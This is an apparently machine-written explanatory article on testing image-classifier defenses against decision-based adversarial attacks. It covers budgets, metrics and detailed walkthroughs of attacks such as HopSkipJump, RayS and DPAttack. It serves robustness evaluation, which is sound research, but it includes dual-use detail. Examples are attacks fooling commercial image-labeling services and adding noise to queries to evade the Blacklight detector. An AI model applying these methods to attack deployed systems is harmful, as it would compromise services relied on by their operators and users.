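# Evaluating Adversarial Defenses Against Decision-Based Attacks: Datasets, Attack Settings and Accuracy Under Attack

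## What a decision-based attack is and what it means to test a defense

An image classifier is a program, today usually a neural network, that takes an image and returns a label from a fixed list. It sometimes mislabels blurred or unusual pictures, and an opponent can also cause mistakes on purpose by changing a photograph's pixel values so slightly that a person sees no difference. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) describes a network that recognises a tiger cat but returns the label "bus" after a small change to the pixels in one particular direction. An input deliberately altered like this, within a stated limit, is an adversarial example. An adversarial attack is a procedure for finding one, and a defense is any change to the classifier, or to the system around it, that is meant to make attacks fail.

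A decision-based attack, also called a hard-label attack, sends the classifier many slightly altered inputs and uses only the label returned for each. To test a defense, researchers run such an attack and count how many images the classifier still gets right. That count depends on many choices about how the test is run, and it tends to overstate how well the defense works.

Adversarial examples are older than modern image classifiers. A taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from the US standards agency NIST (2025) lists work on spam filters from 2004 and dates the first effective methods against neural networks to 2013, when two groups found them independently. It offers more limited evidence from outside the laboratory. Researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain, and the attackers had used cropping, masking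 and blurring rather than an optimization algorithm. Testing a defense with attacks from the research literature therefore measures what a capable attacker could do, which may be well beyond what most attackers do.

### How large a change the attacker may make

Without a limit on the change, an attacker could simply replace the cat with a bus. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, give the usual definition. Let x be an ordinary input with the correct label y. A changed input x′ is an adversarial example if

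D(x, x′) ≤ ε, and the classifier returns a label other than y for x′.

Here D measures the distance between two inputs, and ε, the perturbation budget, is the largest distance the evaluator allows. For images, D is usually one of two measures. An image is a list of numbers, one for each colour of each pixel, which researchers commonly scale to run from 0 to 1. Write δᵢ for the change to the i-th number. Then

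ℓ2 = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²) and ℓ∞ = the largest of |δ₁|, |δ₂|, …, |δₙ|.

The ℓ2 measure is the ordinary length of the change, and the ℓ∞ measure is the size of the largest change to any single number. They permit quite different attacks, so a result under one is little evidence about the other. CIFAR-10, for example, is a standard collection of small colour photographs, each made up of 3,072 numbers (32 × 32 pixels in three colours). For this dataset, the public leaderboard introduced in *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) uses ε = 8/255 (about 0.031) for ℓ∞ and ε = 0.5 for ℓ2. An attacker who moves all 3,072 numbers by the full 8/255 stays within the ℓ∞ limit, but the change has an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 limit. An attacker held to the ℓ2 limit could instead move one number by half its range, about sixteen times what the ℓ∞ limit allows.

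Papers also scale these distances differently. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) normalizes ℓ2 distance by the number of pixels, so its budget of 0.005 can't be compared directly with RobustBench's 0.5.

Both measures assume that a small change leaves the true label alone. That is reasonable for photographs at small ε but makes little sense in domains such as malware, where, as Carlini and colleagues note, the altered program must keep its malicious behaviour and the size of the alteration may not matter. They concede that limits on the size of a change match real threats poorly, but defend them because a model that fails under such a limit will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too. Passing does not guarantee that a model will withstand those conditions.

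Attacks also differ in their goal. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier returns any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a particular wrong label chosen in advance. Every successful targeted attack is also a successful untargeted one, so the targeted goal is in principle harder, and a claim of robustness should cover untargeted attacks. Athalye and colleagues nevertheless prefer to test with targeted attacks on ImageNet, a large photograph collection with 1,000 labels, because an untargeted success there may mean only that a German shepherd was labeled a Doberman.

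### What the attacker sees

In the white-box setting, the attacker has the model's weights and can calculate and follow the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the image raises the model's error fastest. In the black-box setting, the attacker cannot see inside the model and learns from its outputs, one query at a time. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) divides black-box attacks into score-based attacks, where the attacker sees the model's confidence in each label, and decision-based attacks, where the attacker sees only the top label. Both are called query-based attacks.

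A score-based attacker learns more from each query than a decision-based attacker does. Suppose a model is 97% confident that an image shows a cat. A score-based attacker who changes a few pixels and sees the confidence fall to 94% knows that the change helped, and can keep it and try another. A decision-based attacker sees only "cat" both times. The output changes only when the image crosses the decision boundary, the surface in the space of all possible images where the predicted label changes. Decision-based attacks therefore search mostly near this boundary.

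Decision-based attacks need more queries than score-based ones. *Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) reports that the strongest score-based attacks need dozens of queries per adversarial example, while decision-based attacks need thousands. According to *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026), decision-based attacks often need tens of thousands. NIST gives a lower figure for recent black-box techniques, typically fewer than 1,000. These figures are hard to compare unless they are for the same ε, attack goal and model. The query budget, Q, is the number of queries the attacker may make on one input.

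Brendel and colleagues argued in 2017 that attacks using only a model's final decision matter because real applications rarely expose confidence scores. They supported this by fooling two commercial models from the company Clarifai, one that recognizes brands and one that recognizes celebrities. Chen and colleagues also call label-only access the most practical setting. A face recognition service that returns only "match" or "mismatch" is an example.

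In *SoK*, a survey of 164 black-box attacks, Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) note that most public prediction services return scores for at least a few likely labels. Clarifai's models, for example, return up to 200. Their experiment gives a better reason to study label-only attacks than the claim that services hide their scores. They adapted a strong score-based attack to a service that reveals only the top label's confidence, and compared it with a decision-based attack that ignored the score. In targeted attacks with up to 100,000 queries, the decision-based attack usually did better, so attackers may prefer label-only methods even where scores are available. These methods also still work when a service withholds its scores, since it can hardly withhold its labels and remain useful.

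### Four families of defense

The defenses in later sections belong to four families, which interfere with an attack at different points.

- Adversarial training generates adversarial examples while the model is learning and trains the model to give them their correct labels. NIST counts it among the few approaches that have held up, at the price of expensive training and usually some loss of accuracy on ordinary images.
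- Randomized defenses add chance to the input, to the model's weights or internal features, or to its output, so that the same query can get different answers.
- Score-altering defenses leave the label as it is and falsify the confidence scores, so that a score-based attacker follows a false trail. Dashtbani and colleagues, who propose a defense of this type that also uses randomness, state outright that it does not work against decision-based attacks, since the label is all that those attacks read.
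- Stateful defenses remember past queries and flag sequences that look like an attack. Decision-based attacks are a natural target for them, because they send so many nearly identical images.

### Counting successes and failures

Three numbers summarise most evaluations. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the model classifies correctly. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacked inputs for which the attack finds an adversarial example within ε and Q. Accuracy under attack is the share of all test inputs that the model still classifies correctly after the attack, at a stated ε and Q.

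When the evaluator attacks only the inputs that the model first got right, the three fit together. Let N be the number of test inputs, C the number the model classifies correctly, and S the number of those C on which the attack succeeds. Clean accuracy is C/N, ASR is S/C, and the model is still right on C − S inputs. So

accuracy under attack = (C − S)/N = (C/N) × (1 − S/C) = clean accuracy × (1 − ASR).

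Suppose a model classifies 920 of 1,000 test images correctly and an attack then fools it on 552 of those 920. Clean accuracy is 92% and the attack success rate (ASR) is 60%. The model still classifies 368 images correctly, so accuracy under attack is 0.92 × 0.40 = 36.8%.

The identity can convert one paper's numbers into another's, and it shows why ASR alone can rank models badly. If a second model gets only 500 of the 1,000 right and the attack succeeds on 200 of those, its ASR is 40%. That looks better than the first model's 60%, but the second model's accuracy under attack is 30%, which is worse.

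The conversion fails if the denominators differ, and they often do. Carlini and colleagues point out that some papers count an attack as successful only if the model classified the original input correctly, while others count any change from the model's first label. An evaluator might also count the first model's 80 initial errors as successes for the attack, for an ASR of 63.2%. The formula then gives 33.9% instead of the correct 36.8%, because the initial errors count twice. Accuracy figures also use different denominators. Athalye and colleagues cite one defense whose reported accuracy of 32.8% covered only images that the model had first classified correctly. Calculated that way, the first model above would score 40%.

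This counting assumes that the model always gives the same image the same label. A randomized defense may classify an image correctly on one query and incorrectly on the next, so the evaluator must first decide what counts as correct.

### Why a failed attack proves little

Croce and colleagues define robust accuracy as the fraction of inputs for which the classifier returns the correct label under every perturbation within the limit. This is the true robustness that a defense's designers would like to report. An attack tries only some of the permitted changes. If one of them works, an adversarial example certainly exists. If none works, either the input is safe or the attack missed what was there, and the count cannot tell these cases apart. Every input that the attack breaks is an input that the defense fails to protect, but the reverse does not hold, and so

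true robust accuracy ≤ measured accuracy under attack.

Calculating the left-hand side exactly is infeasible for most networks. With ℓ2 or ℓ∞ limits, the problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, so no efficient general method is known. Certified methods instead give a lower bound, often a very pessimistic one, by proving for particular inputs that no permitted change can flip the label.

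A defense's measured accuracy can be much higher under one attack than under another. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defenses from one 2018 conference and found that seven relied on gradients that were useless to the standard attacks. New attacks broke six of the seven completely and one in part. For one of these defenses, combined with adversarial training, changing only the attack reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 80% to 30% at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031.

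Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, propose a test of whether an attack is strong enough to evaluate a defense. They keep most of the defended network but retrain its last layer so that, for each test image, an adversarial example within ε is sure to exist. Then they run the original evaluation's attack on the modified model. An attack that finds no adversarial examples in this model is too weak to support any claim of robustness. The original evaluations of eleven out of thirteen published defenses failed this test. Other researchers had already broken nine of the eleven defenses, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the remaining two.

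Most of these cases involve white-box attacks, but label-only attacks are no more reliable for measuring robustness. Croce and colleagues examined a leaderboard built on RayS, then a leading decision-based attack, and found that it still tended to overstate robustness compared with the defenses' original evaluations.

There is a reply to this, and it has some force. A company that keeps its model's weights secret may not care whether an adversarial example exists somewhere. It wants to know whether an attacker who sees only labels can find one in, say, 10,000 queries. That is a legitimate question, and its answer can be more favourable than true robust accuracy. But a single attack gives only an upper bound on this quantity too, since a better algorithm might succeed with the same 10,000 labels:

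true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under the best possible attack with Q queries ≤ accuracy under the attack actually run.

The middle term also depends heavily on Q. With ten queries per image, even an undefended network will look robust to most decision-based attacks. A high score in a label-only test can result from a small Q or a poorly chosen attack as easily as from a good defense. It also does not show that the model would withstand an attacker who obtained the weights.

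### What the evaluator has to choose

Athalye and colleagues ask that a robustness claim be specific enough for somebody else to refute. For a decision-based test, such a claim might read: on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images drawn at random, the model is still correct on 36.8% after an untargeted HopSkipJump attack (a method that estimates the direction of the decision boundary from labels) with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 and 10,000 queries per image. Each part of that sentence is a decision that can move the number:

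- the attack, including its settings and whether anyone adapted it to the defense;
- ε, and the distance measure that goes with it;
- Q, counted per input;
- the goal, untargeted or targeted, and in the targeted case how the evaluator picks the target labels;
- the dataset;
- the sample, meaning how many inputs, how the evaluator drew them, and whether they include ones the model already got wrong;
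- the measure, which may be accuracy at a single ε and Q, a robustness curve that plots accuracy over a range of either, or the median distance, the median size of the smallest successful change the attack found within Q queries.

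## How decision-based attacks work, step by step

Most decision-based attacks start from an image that the model already misclassifies, rather than from the original image as white-box attacks usually do, because labels give almost no information until an image crosses the decision boundary. The starting image can be very different from the original. The attack moves it towards the original, using queries to check that the label stays wrong, and succeeds if the remaining distance is at most ε when the queries run out.

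Finding a starting image is usually easy. In an untargeted attack, random noise usually works, since the model is unlikely to give it the same label as the original image. In a targeted attack, the attacker can use any image that the model classifies as the target label.

Let x* be the original image, x_t the attack's image in round t, and d the number of values in the image, which is 3,072 for CIFAR-10 and 150,528 for ImageNet at the usual 224 × 224 pixels. Let φ(x) be the result of querying the model with x, where φ(x) = +1 if x fools the model in the way the attacker wants and −1 otherwise.

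### The Boundary Attack

Brendel and colleagues introduced the Boundary Attack, the first decision-based attack that worked on large image networks. It is a random walk along the decision boundary, and each step has two parts. The attack first draws random noise, scales it to a small fraction of the current distance from the original image, and uses it to move sideways, keeping that distance the same. If a query shows that the new image still fools the model, the attack takes a small step straight towards the original and queries again. It discards any move that restores the correct label.

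The only settings that matter are the lengths of the sideways and inward steps, and the attack adjusts both as it runs. If the boundary is nearly flat around the current image, about half of all sideways steps should still fool the model. The attack shortens the sideways step when far fewer do and lengthens it when about half or more do. It also shortens the inward step when too many inward moves fail, and it has converged when that step reaches zero.

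The Boundary Attack finds very small perturbations, but on ResNet-50, a standard ImageNet network, it needed about 1.2 million predictions per image to converge. The Carlini–Wagner attack, a strong white-box method, needed only 16,000 predictions and as many gradient calculations, but its median perturbation (by mean squared change) was more than twice as large. The Boundary Attack reaches changes that a person would hardly notice long before it converges, so a usable adversarial example takes far fewer than 1.2 million predictions.

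Label-only attacks are useful for testing defenses because hiding the gradient does not stop them. Brendel and colleagues showed this with defensive distillation, a training method that leaves the model with almost no usable gradient. A simple gradient attack failed completely against distilled networks, but the Boundary Attack still succeeded. Its perturbations were about 8% longer than on the ordinary network for MNIST (small images of handwritten digits) and about 50% longer for CIFAR-10.

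Randomized defenses can make the walk reject a good move or accept one that has actually crossed back to the correct side. The walk also queries a long chain of similar images, which exposes it to stateful defenses.

### HopSkipJump: one round in full

The Boundary Attack makes little use of rejected moves, while HopSkipJump, from Chen and colleagues, also uses failed probes. It sends a batch of random probes around a point on the boundary and combines all the answers to estimate the direction perpendicular to the boundary. Each round consists of a binary search, a batch of probes and a step.

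**Binary search to the boundary.** Each round starts with an image that fools the model, and the attack tests the midpoint between this image and the original. If the midpoint also fools the model, the boundary lies between the midpoint and the original. Otherwise, it lies in the other half. The attack keeps halving the interval until it is shorter than a fraction θ of its starting length, then takes the end that fools the model as x_t. Chen and colleagues set θ to d^(−3/2) for ℓ2 and d^(−2) for ℓ∞, so an ℓ2 search takes 18 queries on CIFAR-10 and 26 on ImageNet.

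A randomized defense can badly disrupt the binary search, because one wrong answer makes the search discard the half that contains the boundary, and no later answer corrects the mistake. Chen and colleagues saw this problem with region-based classification, a defense that takes a majority vote over random points around the input. The attack became unstable, and they had to raise θ to 0.01, which stops the search after about seven halvings. With that change, HopSkipJump fooled the defended MNIST model on 82% of images with 2,000 queries at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3. A later variant, PopSkipJump, replaces the binary search with one that tolerates noisy answers.

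**Estimating the direction.** The attack draws B random directions u_1, …, u_B, each of length 1, and queries the model at a small distance δ from x_t in each direction. It then calculates

(1/B) Σ φ(x_t + δu_b) u_b, summed over b = 1, …, B.

The attack adds the random directions that fooled the model and subtracts those that did not. The parts of these directions that run along the boundary mostly cancel, so the result points roughly straight across it into the region of wrong labels.

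The estimate has a bias, because the boundary curves and the probes sit a distance δ away from it. Chen and colleagues prove that the cosine of the angle between the average estimate and the true direction is at least

1 − 9L²δ²d² / (8‖∇S‖²),

where S is the margin by which the wrong label beats the right one, ∇S is its gradient at x_t, and L limits how fast that gradient can change. A cosine of 1 means perfect alignment. The bias vanishes as δ shrinks, and δ has to shrink in proportion to 1/d to keep the bound from worsening on larger images. The attack therefore sets δ to the current distance from the original divided by d.

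The attack also corrects for the binary search never stopping exactly on the boundary. Suppose x_t lies slightly inside the wrong-label region, and 70 of 100 probes fool the model. With successes scored as +1 and failures as −1, the average answer is 0.4. The attack subtracts this average from each answer, so successful probes get a weight of 0.6 and unsuccessful ones a weight of −1.4, and it divides the sum by B − 1 instead of B. This reduces the random error of the estimate when the answers are lopsided.

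Noise weakens the probes as well. If a randomized defense flips each answer independently with probability p, the useful part of the estimate is multiplied by 1 − 2p, while the random scatter stays about the same. The attacker then needs roughly 1/(1 − 2p)² times as many probes for the same accuracy, which is 1.6 times as many at p = 10% and four times at p = 25%. Extra probes may not help if noise has already sent the binary search to the wrong place, because the probes there can all return the same answer, and subtracting the average then leaves an estimate of zero.

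The probes are also the queries a stateful defense is most likely to catch, because they are nearly identical. At an ℓ2 distance of 3 from a CIFAR-10 original, δ is about 0.001, and a typical pixel value changes by about 0.00002, roughly 1/200 of one brightness level in an ordinary image file. A service that rounds its inputs to such levels would erase most of the difference between probes, so an attack that works on unrounded values in the lab may need a larger δ against a real service.

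**Choosing the step.** The attack moves from x_t along the estimated direction, further into the wrong-label region. It first tries a step of length ‖x_t − x*‖/√t, the distance from the original divided by the square root of the round number. If the new image does not fool the model, the attack halves the step and tries again. For ℓ∞ it uses only the sign of each value in the estimate, so every pixel value moves by the same amount. The next round begins with another binary search towards the original, which usually brings the image closer than before.

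All of these steps depend on queries near the boundary. Chen and colleagues point out that a defense could exploit this by limiting those queries, or by widening the boundary into a band of low-confidence inputs that the model labels "unknown".

### Counting the queries

HopSkipJump sends 100 probes in its first round and about 100√t in round t, so the direction estimates get more accurate as the image gets closer. Its cost in round t is

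binary search + 100√t probes + at least one query to check the step.

With ℓ2 on CIFAR-10, the first round uses about 120 queries and the 25th about 520. In total, 1,000 queries are enough for about five rounds, 10,000 for about 26, and 25,000 for about 50. In a 10,000-query test, roughly 95% of the queries are probes.

Chen and colleagues attacked an undefended CIFAR-10 network and found that the median ℓ2 distance fell from 0.56 after 1,000 queries to 0.21 after 5,000 and 0.13 after 20,000. With a budget of only 1,000 queries, more than half of the attacks would therefore fail at ε = 0.5, even though the network has no defense. The Boundary Attack was much slower on the same network, with medians of 2.78, 2.34 and 0.27 at the same query counts.

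### Sign-OPT, Sign Flip and RayS

Other attacks search for the direction in which the original image has to move the shortest distance before its label changes. Sign-OPT, which suits ℓ2, tilts the current direction slightly in about 200 random ways, uses one query per tilt to check whether the boundary gets closer, and combines the yes-or-no answers into an update. The Sign Flip attack, from 2020, gradually shrinks the largest allowed pixel change and randomly flips the sign of some of the changes, keeping the flips that still fool the model. RayS considers only directions in which every value moves up or down by the same amount. It flips the signs of large blocks of values, keeps a flip if the boundary gets closer, and then moves on to smaller blocks. Sign Flip and RayS both suit ℓ∞ but do poorly under ℓ2, because they change almost every value by close to the maximum. On ImageNet, changing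 every value by 0.05 gives an ℓ2 distance of about 19, while HopSkipJump reached a median ℓ2 distance of 0.84 with 20,000 queries on one ImageNet network.

Choosing the wrong attack for the norm can make an undefended model look robust. In *ADBA*, Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2024) attacked six undefended ImageNet networks, using 1,000 correctly classified images per network, an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05 and 10,000 queries per image. RayS succeeded on 98.8% to 100% of the images, Sign-OPT on 17.6% to 42.5%, and HopSkipJump on 12.7% to 29.5%. ResNet-50 still classified 87.3% of its images correctly under HopSkipJump, but only 1.2% under RayS.

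The HopSkipJump figures are suspiciously low, however. Chen and colleagues measured a median ℓ∞ distance of 0.017 after 5,000 queries on a 50-layer ResNet for ImageNet, so more than half of their attacks would have succeeded at 0.05. Wang and colleagues report a success rate of 12.7% with 10,000 queries. Different pretrained weights, an ℓ2 version of the attack or unsuitable settings might explain some of the gap. Results for an older attack in a paper that proposes a newer one are weak evidence of the older attack's strength. An evaluator should first check that an attack reproduces its published results on an undefended model.

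### Faster searches over signs: ADBA and DPAttack

RayS uses about ten queries to measure the distance to the boundary along each promising direction. ADBA avoids these queries by comparing two directions without measuring the exact distance along either. It tests both at the same trial distance, and if only one fools the model, that direction is better. If both succeed or both fail, it changes the trial distance and tries again.

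The best trial distance is the median of the likely boundary distances. Each direction then fools the model with probability ½, and the two results differ with probability 2 × ½ × ½ = ½. Each trial uses two queries, so a comparison takes two trials on average, or four queries. This calculation assumes that the two boundary distances are independent, but the measured averages were close to this, between 3.4 and 3.9 queries. On ResNet-50, the mean number of queries per successful attack fell from 1,244 for RayS to 686 for the median version of ADBA.

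*Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces DPAttack, which improves both the starting direction and the search. RayS and ADBA begin with the same change to every value. DPAttack instead splits the original image into small blocks and measures how strongly each spatial frequency varies across them, using the transform used in JPEG compression. It then draws noise with the same frequency profile and keeps only the signs. This takes no queries, and it works because models tend to be most sensitive to the frequencies that vary most in ordinary images. On ResNet-50, the average ℓ∞ distance to the boundary along this starting direction was 0.078, compared with 0.518 for RayS and 0.354 for ADBA. The search then flips whole runs of equal signs, whereas RayS and ADBA flip blocks of equal size that can cut across the pattern.

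The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded against an undefended ResNet-50 in Liu and colleagues' experiments, which used 200 ImageNet images and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05. The DPAttack figures are for the version that chooses its block size separately for each image.

| Queries allowed | HopSkipJump | TtBA | RayS | ADBA | DPAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6.0 | 0.0 | 16.5 | 22.5 | 55.0 |
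| 100 | 15.0 | 7.5 | 25.0 | 49.5 | 66.0 |
| 1,000 | 20.5 | 32.5 | 89.5 | 93.5 | 97.5 |
| 5,000 | 21.0 | 67.5 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

DPAttack's large advantage at 50 queries is gone at 5,000. HopSkipJump barely improves after the first few hundred queries, which again does not match its original results.

At the same ε, DPAttack also fooled commercial image-labeling services. It succeeded on all tested images against Google's service, 90% against Baidu's and 75% against Tencent's, with about 20 queries per successful attack. ADBA succeeded on 53%, 65% and 33%, respectively. Liu and colleagues tested only untargeted attacks and expect targeted ones to be harder, because their starting noise contains nothing that steers the image towards a particular label.

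Adversarially trained models held up much better. With 1,000 queries, the best version of DPAttack succeeded on 22.5% of images for a CIFAR-10 model and 50.5% for an ImageNet model, compared with 20.5% and 44.5% for RayS and 4.5% and 10.5% for HopSkipJump. The CIFAR-10 difference between DPAttack and RayS is four of 200 images and could easily be chance. Both attacks beat HopSkipJump by far too much for chance to explain, and testing with HopSkipJump alone would have made these models look considerably safer than they are.

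Liu and colleagues also tested Blacklight, a stateful defense that computes a short fingerprint of each query and flags queries whose fingerprints match too closely. They allowed 100 queries per image against an ImageNet classifier. Blacklight detected HopSkipJump, TtBA, RayS and ADBA every time, after an average of 2 to 11 queries. It detected standard DPAttack on about 77% of images. When they added random noise to each DPAttack query so that the fingerprints no longer matched, detection fell to zero and the attack's success rate rose from about 23% to 41–43%, depending on the version.

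This result shows that Blacklight, at its published settings, can miss an attack that succeeds within 100 queries. It is weaker evidence that DPAttack evades detection better than its rivals, because the rivals ran without added noise. The noise was also added specifically for this defense, so the zero comes from an adaptive attack and the 77% from a fixed one.

*Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (2025) reduces the number of queries this kind of search makes to the target by using substitute models, which the attacker can inspect, to identify promising directions.

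### TtBA and DACES

Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2025) introduced TtBA, which stays closer to HopSkipJump. It estimates the normal, the direction straight across the boundary, and mixes it with the current direction from the original. A weight k sets how much of the normal goes into the mix. A binary search finds k_bridge, the value of k at which the mixed direction meets the boundary at the same distance as the current one. The boundary is closer somewhere between zero and k_bridge, and the group observed that two-thirds of k_bridge is close to the best choice. They report better results than earlier attacks on most of the datasets and models they tried, but the results in the table above are less favorable at small budgets. Liu and colleagues say that attacks of this type typically need many queries to estimate the normal.

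DACES, which Duwe, Münz and Hoos present in *Towards Consistent and Efficient Decision-based Attacks*, is an evolution strategy, a method that uses the best candidates in each generation to shape the next. It does not estimate the boundary's direction. In each generation, the attack draws 23 candidate perturbations from a random distribution, ranks them by ℓ2 size with a heavy penalty for any that fail to fool the model, and shifts the distribution towards the best. On ImageNet, it searches over a coarse 16 × 16 grid of colour changes and enlarges the result to full size, which reduces the search from 150,528 values to 768.

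To save queries, DACES classifies only the smallest candidate at first, then about 30% of the candidates as the search nears the boundary, and all 23 only once most of that 30% have crossed it. This allowed 80% more generations within the same 30,000 queries.

An automatic tuning program chose DACES's many settings to minimize the area under the curve of distance against queries. This measure depends on how early an attack gets close as well as on its final distance. The rival attacks kept their original settings, which gives DACES some advantage, though the tuning mainly helped below about 10,000 queries.

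The best attack depended on the network and the dataset. The table shows the median ℓ2 distance after 30,000 queries on undefended networks. A smaller distance means a stronger attack. VGG-16 and ViT are other image classifiers, and CIFAR-100 is similar to CIFAR-10 but has 100 labels.

| Attack | ResNet-50, ImageNet | VGG-16, ImageNet | ViT, ImageNet | ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
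| DACES | 1.25 | 1.45 | 2.25 | 0.12 |
| HopSkipJump | 1.48 | 1.29 | 2.63 | 0.09 |
| CGBA | 4.36 | 0.70 | 1.10 | 0.58 |
| (1+1)-CMA-ES | 1.36 | 1.07 | 2.30 | 0.13 |
| Triangle Attack | 3.96 | 3.85 | 7.78 | 1.59 |

CGBA, which searches along a curved path between a boundary point and the original, was the best attack on two of the ImageNet networks and the worst on ResNet-50. DACES ranked first on ImageNet by average area under the curve, but third on CIFAR-100. Duwe and colleagues also calculated the result of running all five attacks and keeping the smallest perturbation for each ImageNet image. The average distance was 1.44, or 2.26 without DACES. Running several attacks therefore gives a much tighter estimate of a model's weakness than running any one alone, but takes more computing time.

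### Settings that an evaluation should report

So that others can repeat the test, a report should give the attack's name, the norm it minimises, ε, Q and the following details.

- The starting image or direction. Liu and colleagues ran the same search on an adversarially trained ImageNet model from several starts, with 500 queries each. It succeeded on 16.5% of images when it started from Gaussian noise and on 45.0% when it started by changing every value equally. Targeted attacks have a similar problem, and Chen and colleagues suspect that a badly chosen starting image can trap HopSkipJump far from the original.
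- The number of probes per round and how it grows, since this decides how many rounds the query budget will buy. The distance δ from the boundary point to the probes belongs here too.
- The step rule, including the first step length, what happens when a step fails, and the threshold at which the binary search stops. As region-based classification showed, a threshold that works on an ordinary model can fail on a randomized one.
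- The random seeds and the number of repeated runs. Brendel and colleagues ran the Boundary Attack ten times on one image and it settled on two quite different perturbations, though of similar size. Duwe and colleagues averaged DACES over ten seeds. ADBA makes no random choices, so on a model that always gives the same answer a second run adds nothing, but a randomized defense would bring chance back in and make repeated runs necessary.

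## Attack budgets: how much change and how many queries to allow

No theory gives the right value for the perturbation budget ε or the query budget Q, and most papers take their limits from earlier papers. On ImageNet, published ℓ∞ budgets differ by a factor of almost seven, and query budgets by a factor of 100 or more.

### Choosing ε

By definition, a person should still give an adversarial example its original label, which limits how large ε can be. Below that limit, researchers mostly reuse the value from earlier work on the same dataset so that readers can compare results. For ℓ∞ on CIFAR-10 that value is 8/255, which many papers round to 0.03. ImageNet has no settled value. *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of more than 50 black-box attacks, uses 0.03, and Liu and colleagues use 0.05. *GuidedRay* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a study of targeted label-only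 attacks, uses 0.2, which allows every pixel value to change by up to 51 of the 255 brightness levels. A change that large is easy to see.

Tests of an adversarially trained model should take into account its training budget, the size of the changes used in training. Zheng and colleagues attack one ImageNet network trained at ℓ∞ 8/255 and another trained at 1/255, both at 0.03. The second network faces changes almost eight times larger than any in its training. A low score there is a fair finding about the model, but it is little evidence of whether the training worked as intended. Testing at the training budget and at one larger value would show both whether the training worked and how well the model withstands larger changes.

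Compressing images before they reach the model can also weaken an attack. Panebianco, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025), in *How stealthy is stealthy?*, used score-based attacks with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 to make a classifier label cats as dogs, then compressed the resulting images as JPEG files. After compression, the classifier kept nearly all its confidence in the wrong label for only 2% of the images from the SimBA attack and 15% of those from the Square Attack. An evaluator of a service that compresses uploads should therefore include the compression in the system under test, because raising ε to compensate would be a guess.

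### Why one ℓ2 number means different things at different sizes

An ℓ2 budget covers the whole image, so its effect on each value depends on how many values there are. If an attacker spreads a change of length ε evenly over d values, each one moves by

ε/√d, or 255 × ε/√d brightness levels.

| ℓ2 budget | Image | Number of values, d | √d | Change per value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 32 × 32 × 3 | 3,072 | 55.4 | 2.3/255 |
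| 3 | 32 × 32 × 3 | 3,072 | 55.4 | 13.8/255 |
| 3 | 224 × 224 × 3 | 150,528 | 388 | 2.0/255 |

An ImageNet picture is seven times as wide and seven times as high as a CIFAR-10 picture, so it has 49 times as many values. For the same change per value, the ℓ2 distance grows with the square root of the number of values, so a budget of 3 on ImageNet is equivalent to 3/7, or about 0.43, on CIFAR-10. The usual budgets of 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 3 for ImageNet are therefore about equally strict.

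An ℓ2 budget chosen for ImageNet is too large for CIFAR-10, and one chosen for CIFAR-10 is too small for ImageNet. At ℓ2 = 3, an attacker on CIFAR-10 can change every value by 13.8 brightness levels, well past the usual ℓ∞ limit of 8. At ℓ2 = 0.5 on ImageNet, a change spread evenly over the image is about a third of a level per value, and saving the image with 8-bit values would round it away.

Attackers don't have to spread the change evenly. An ℓ2 budget of 3 is enough to turn three black pixels white in an image of any size, since that changes nine color values by 1 each and √9 = 3. Three pixels are a larger share of an image with 1,024 pixels than of one with 50,176.

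Some papers report mean squared error instead, which is the squared ℓ2 distance divided by d. A budget of ℓ2 = 3 on ImageNet equals a mean squared error of about 0.00006.

An ℓ∞ limit allows the same change to each value at every image size, but it does not make attacks equally hard. A limit of 0.03 allows an ℓ2 distance of up to 1.7 on CIFAR-10 and 11.6 on ImageNet. Zheng and colleagues resized ImageNet pictures to between 32 and 400 pixels a side and attacked them all at ℓ∞ 0.03. Every type of attack failed considerably more often on the small pictures. They explain that an attacker with fewer values to change has fewer directions to choose from, and the shortest permitted route to the decision boundary gets longer. If a defense scores better on CIFAR-10 than on ImageNet at the same ℓ∞ budget, image size may explain some of the difference.

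### Varying ε in a decision-based test

When Zheng and colleagues increased ε for score-based attacks, success rates rose steeply. The Square Attack's, for example, rose from 31% at ℓ∞ 1/255 to 100% at 32/255. They did not vary ε for decision-based attacks because, they argued, such a limit does not apply to an attack that starts from a misclassified image and works back towards the original.

This reason is weak. Many decision-based attacks can run without ε, but the evaluator still needs it to count successes, and the benchmark holds these attacks to 0.03 for ℓ∞ and 3 for ℓ2. Varying ε also takes less computation for these attacks than for others, because a single run gives the smallest successful change found for each image. The evaluator can then count how many of these changes fall within any ε without another query. This requires the attack to continue after it reaches the first ε of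 interest, which some implementations do not do by default.

### Choosing Q

For untargeted attacks, Liu and colleagues report budgets from 5 to 5,000 queries per image. Zheng and colleagues stop at 10,000, the same limit used in the ADBA experiments, and the DACES comparison used up to 30,000. Targeted attacks need more queries, and Zheng and colleagues allow them 100,000 because most of their targeted attacks would not have produced an adversarial example within 10,000. Yuan and colleagues nevertheless report targeted results at 500 to 5,000 queries, which show how a small Q affects an evaluation.

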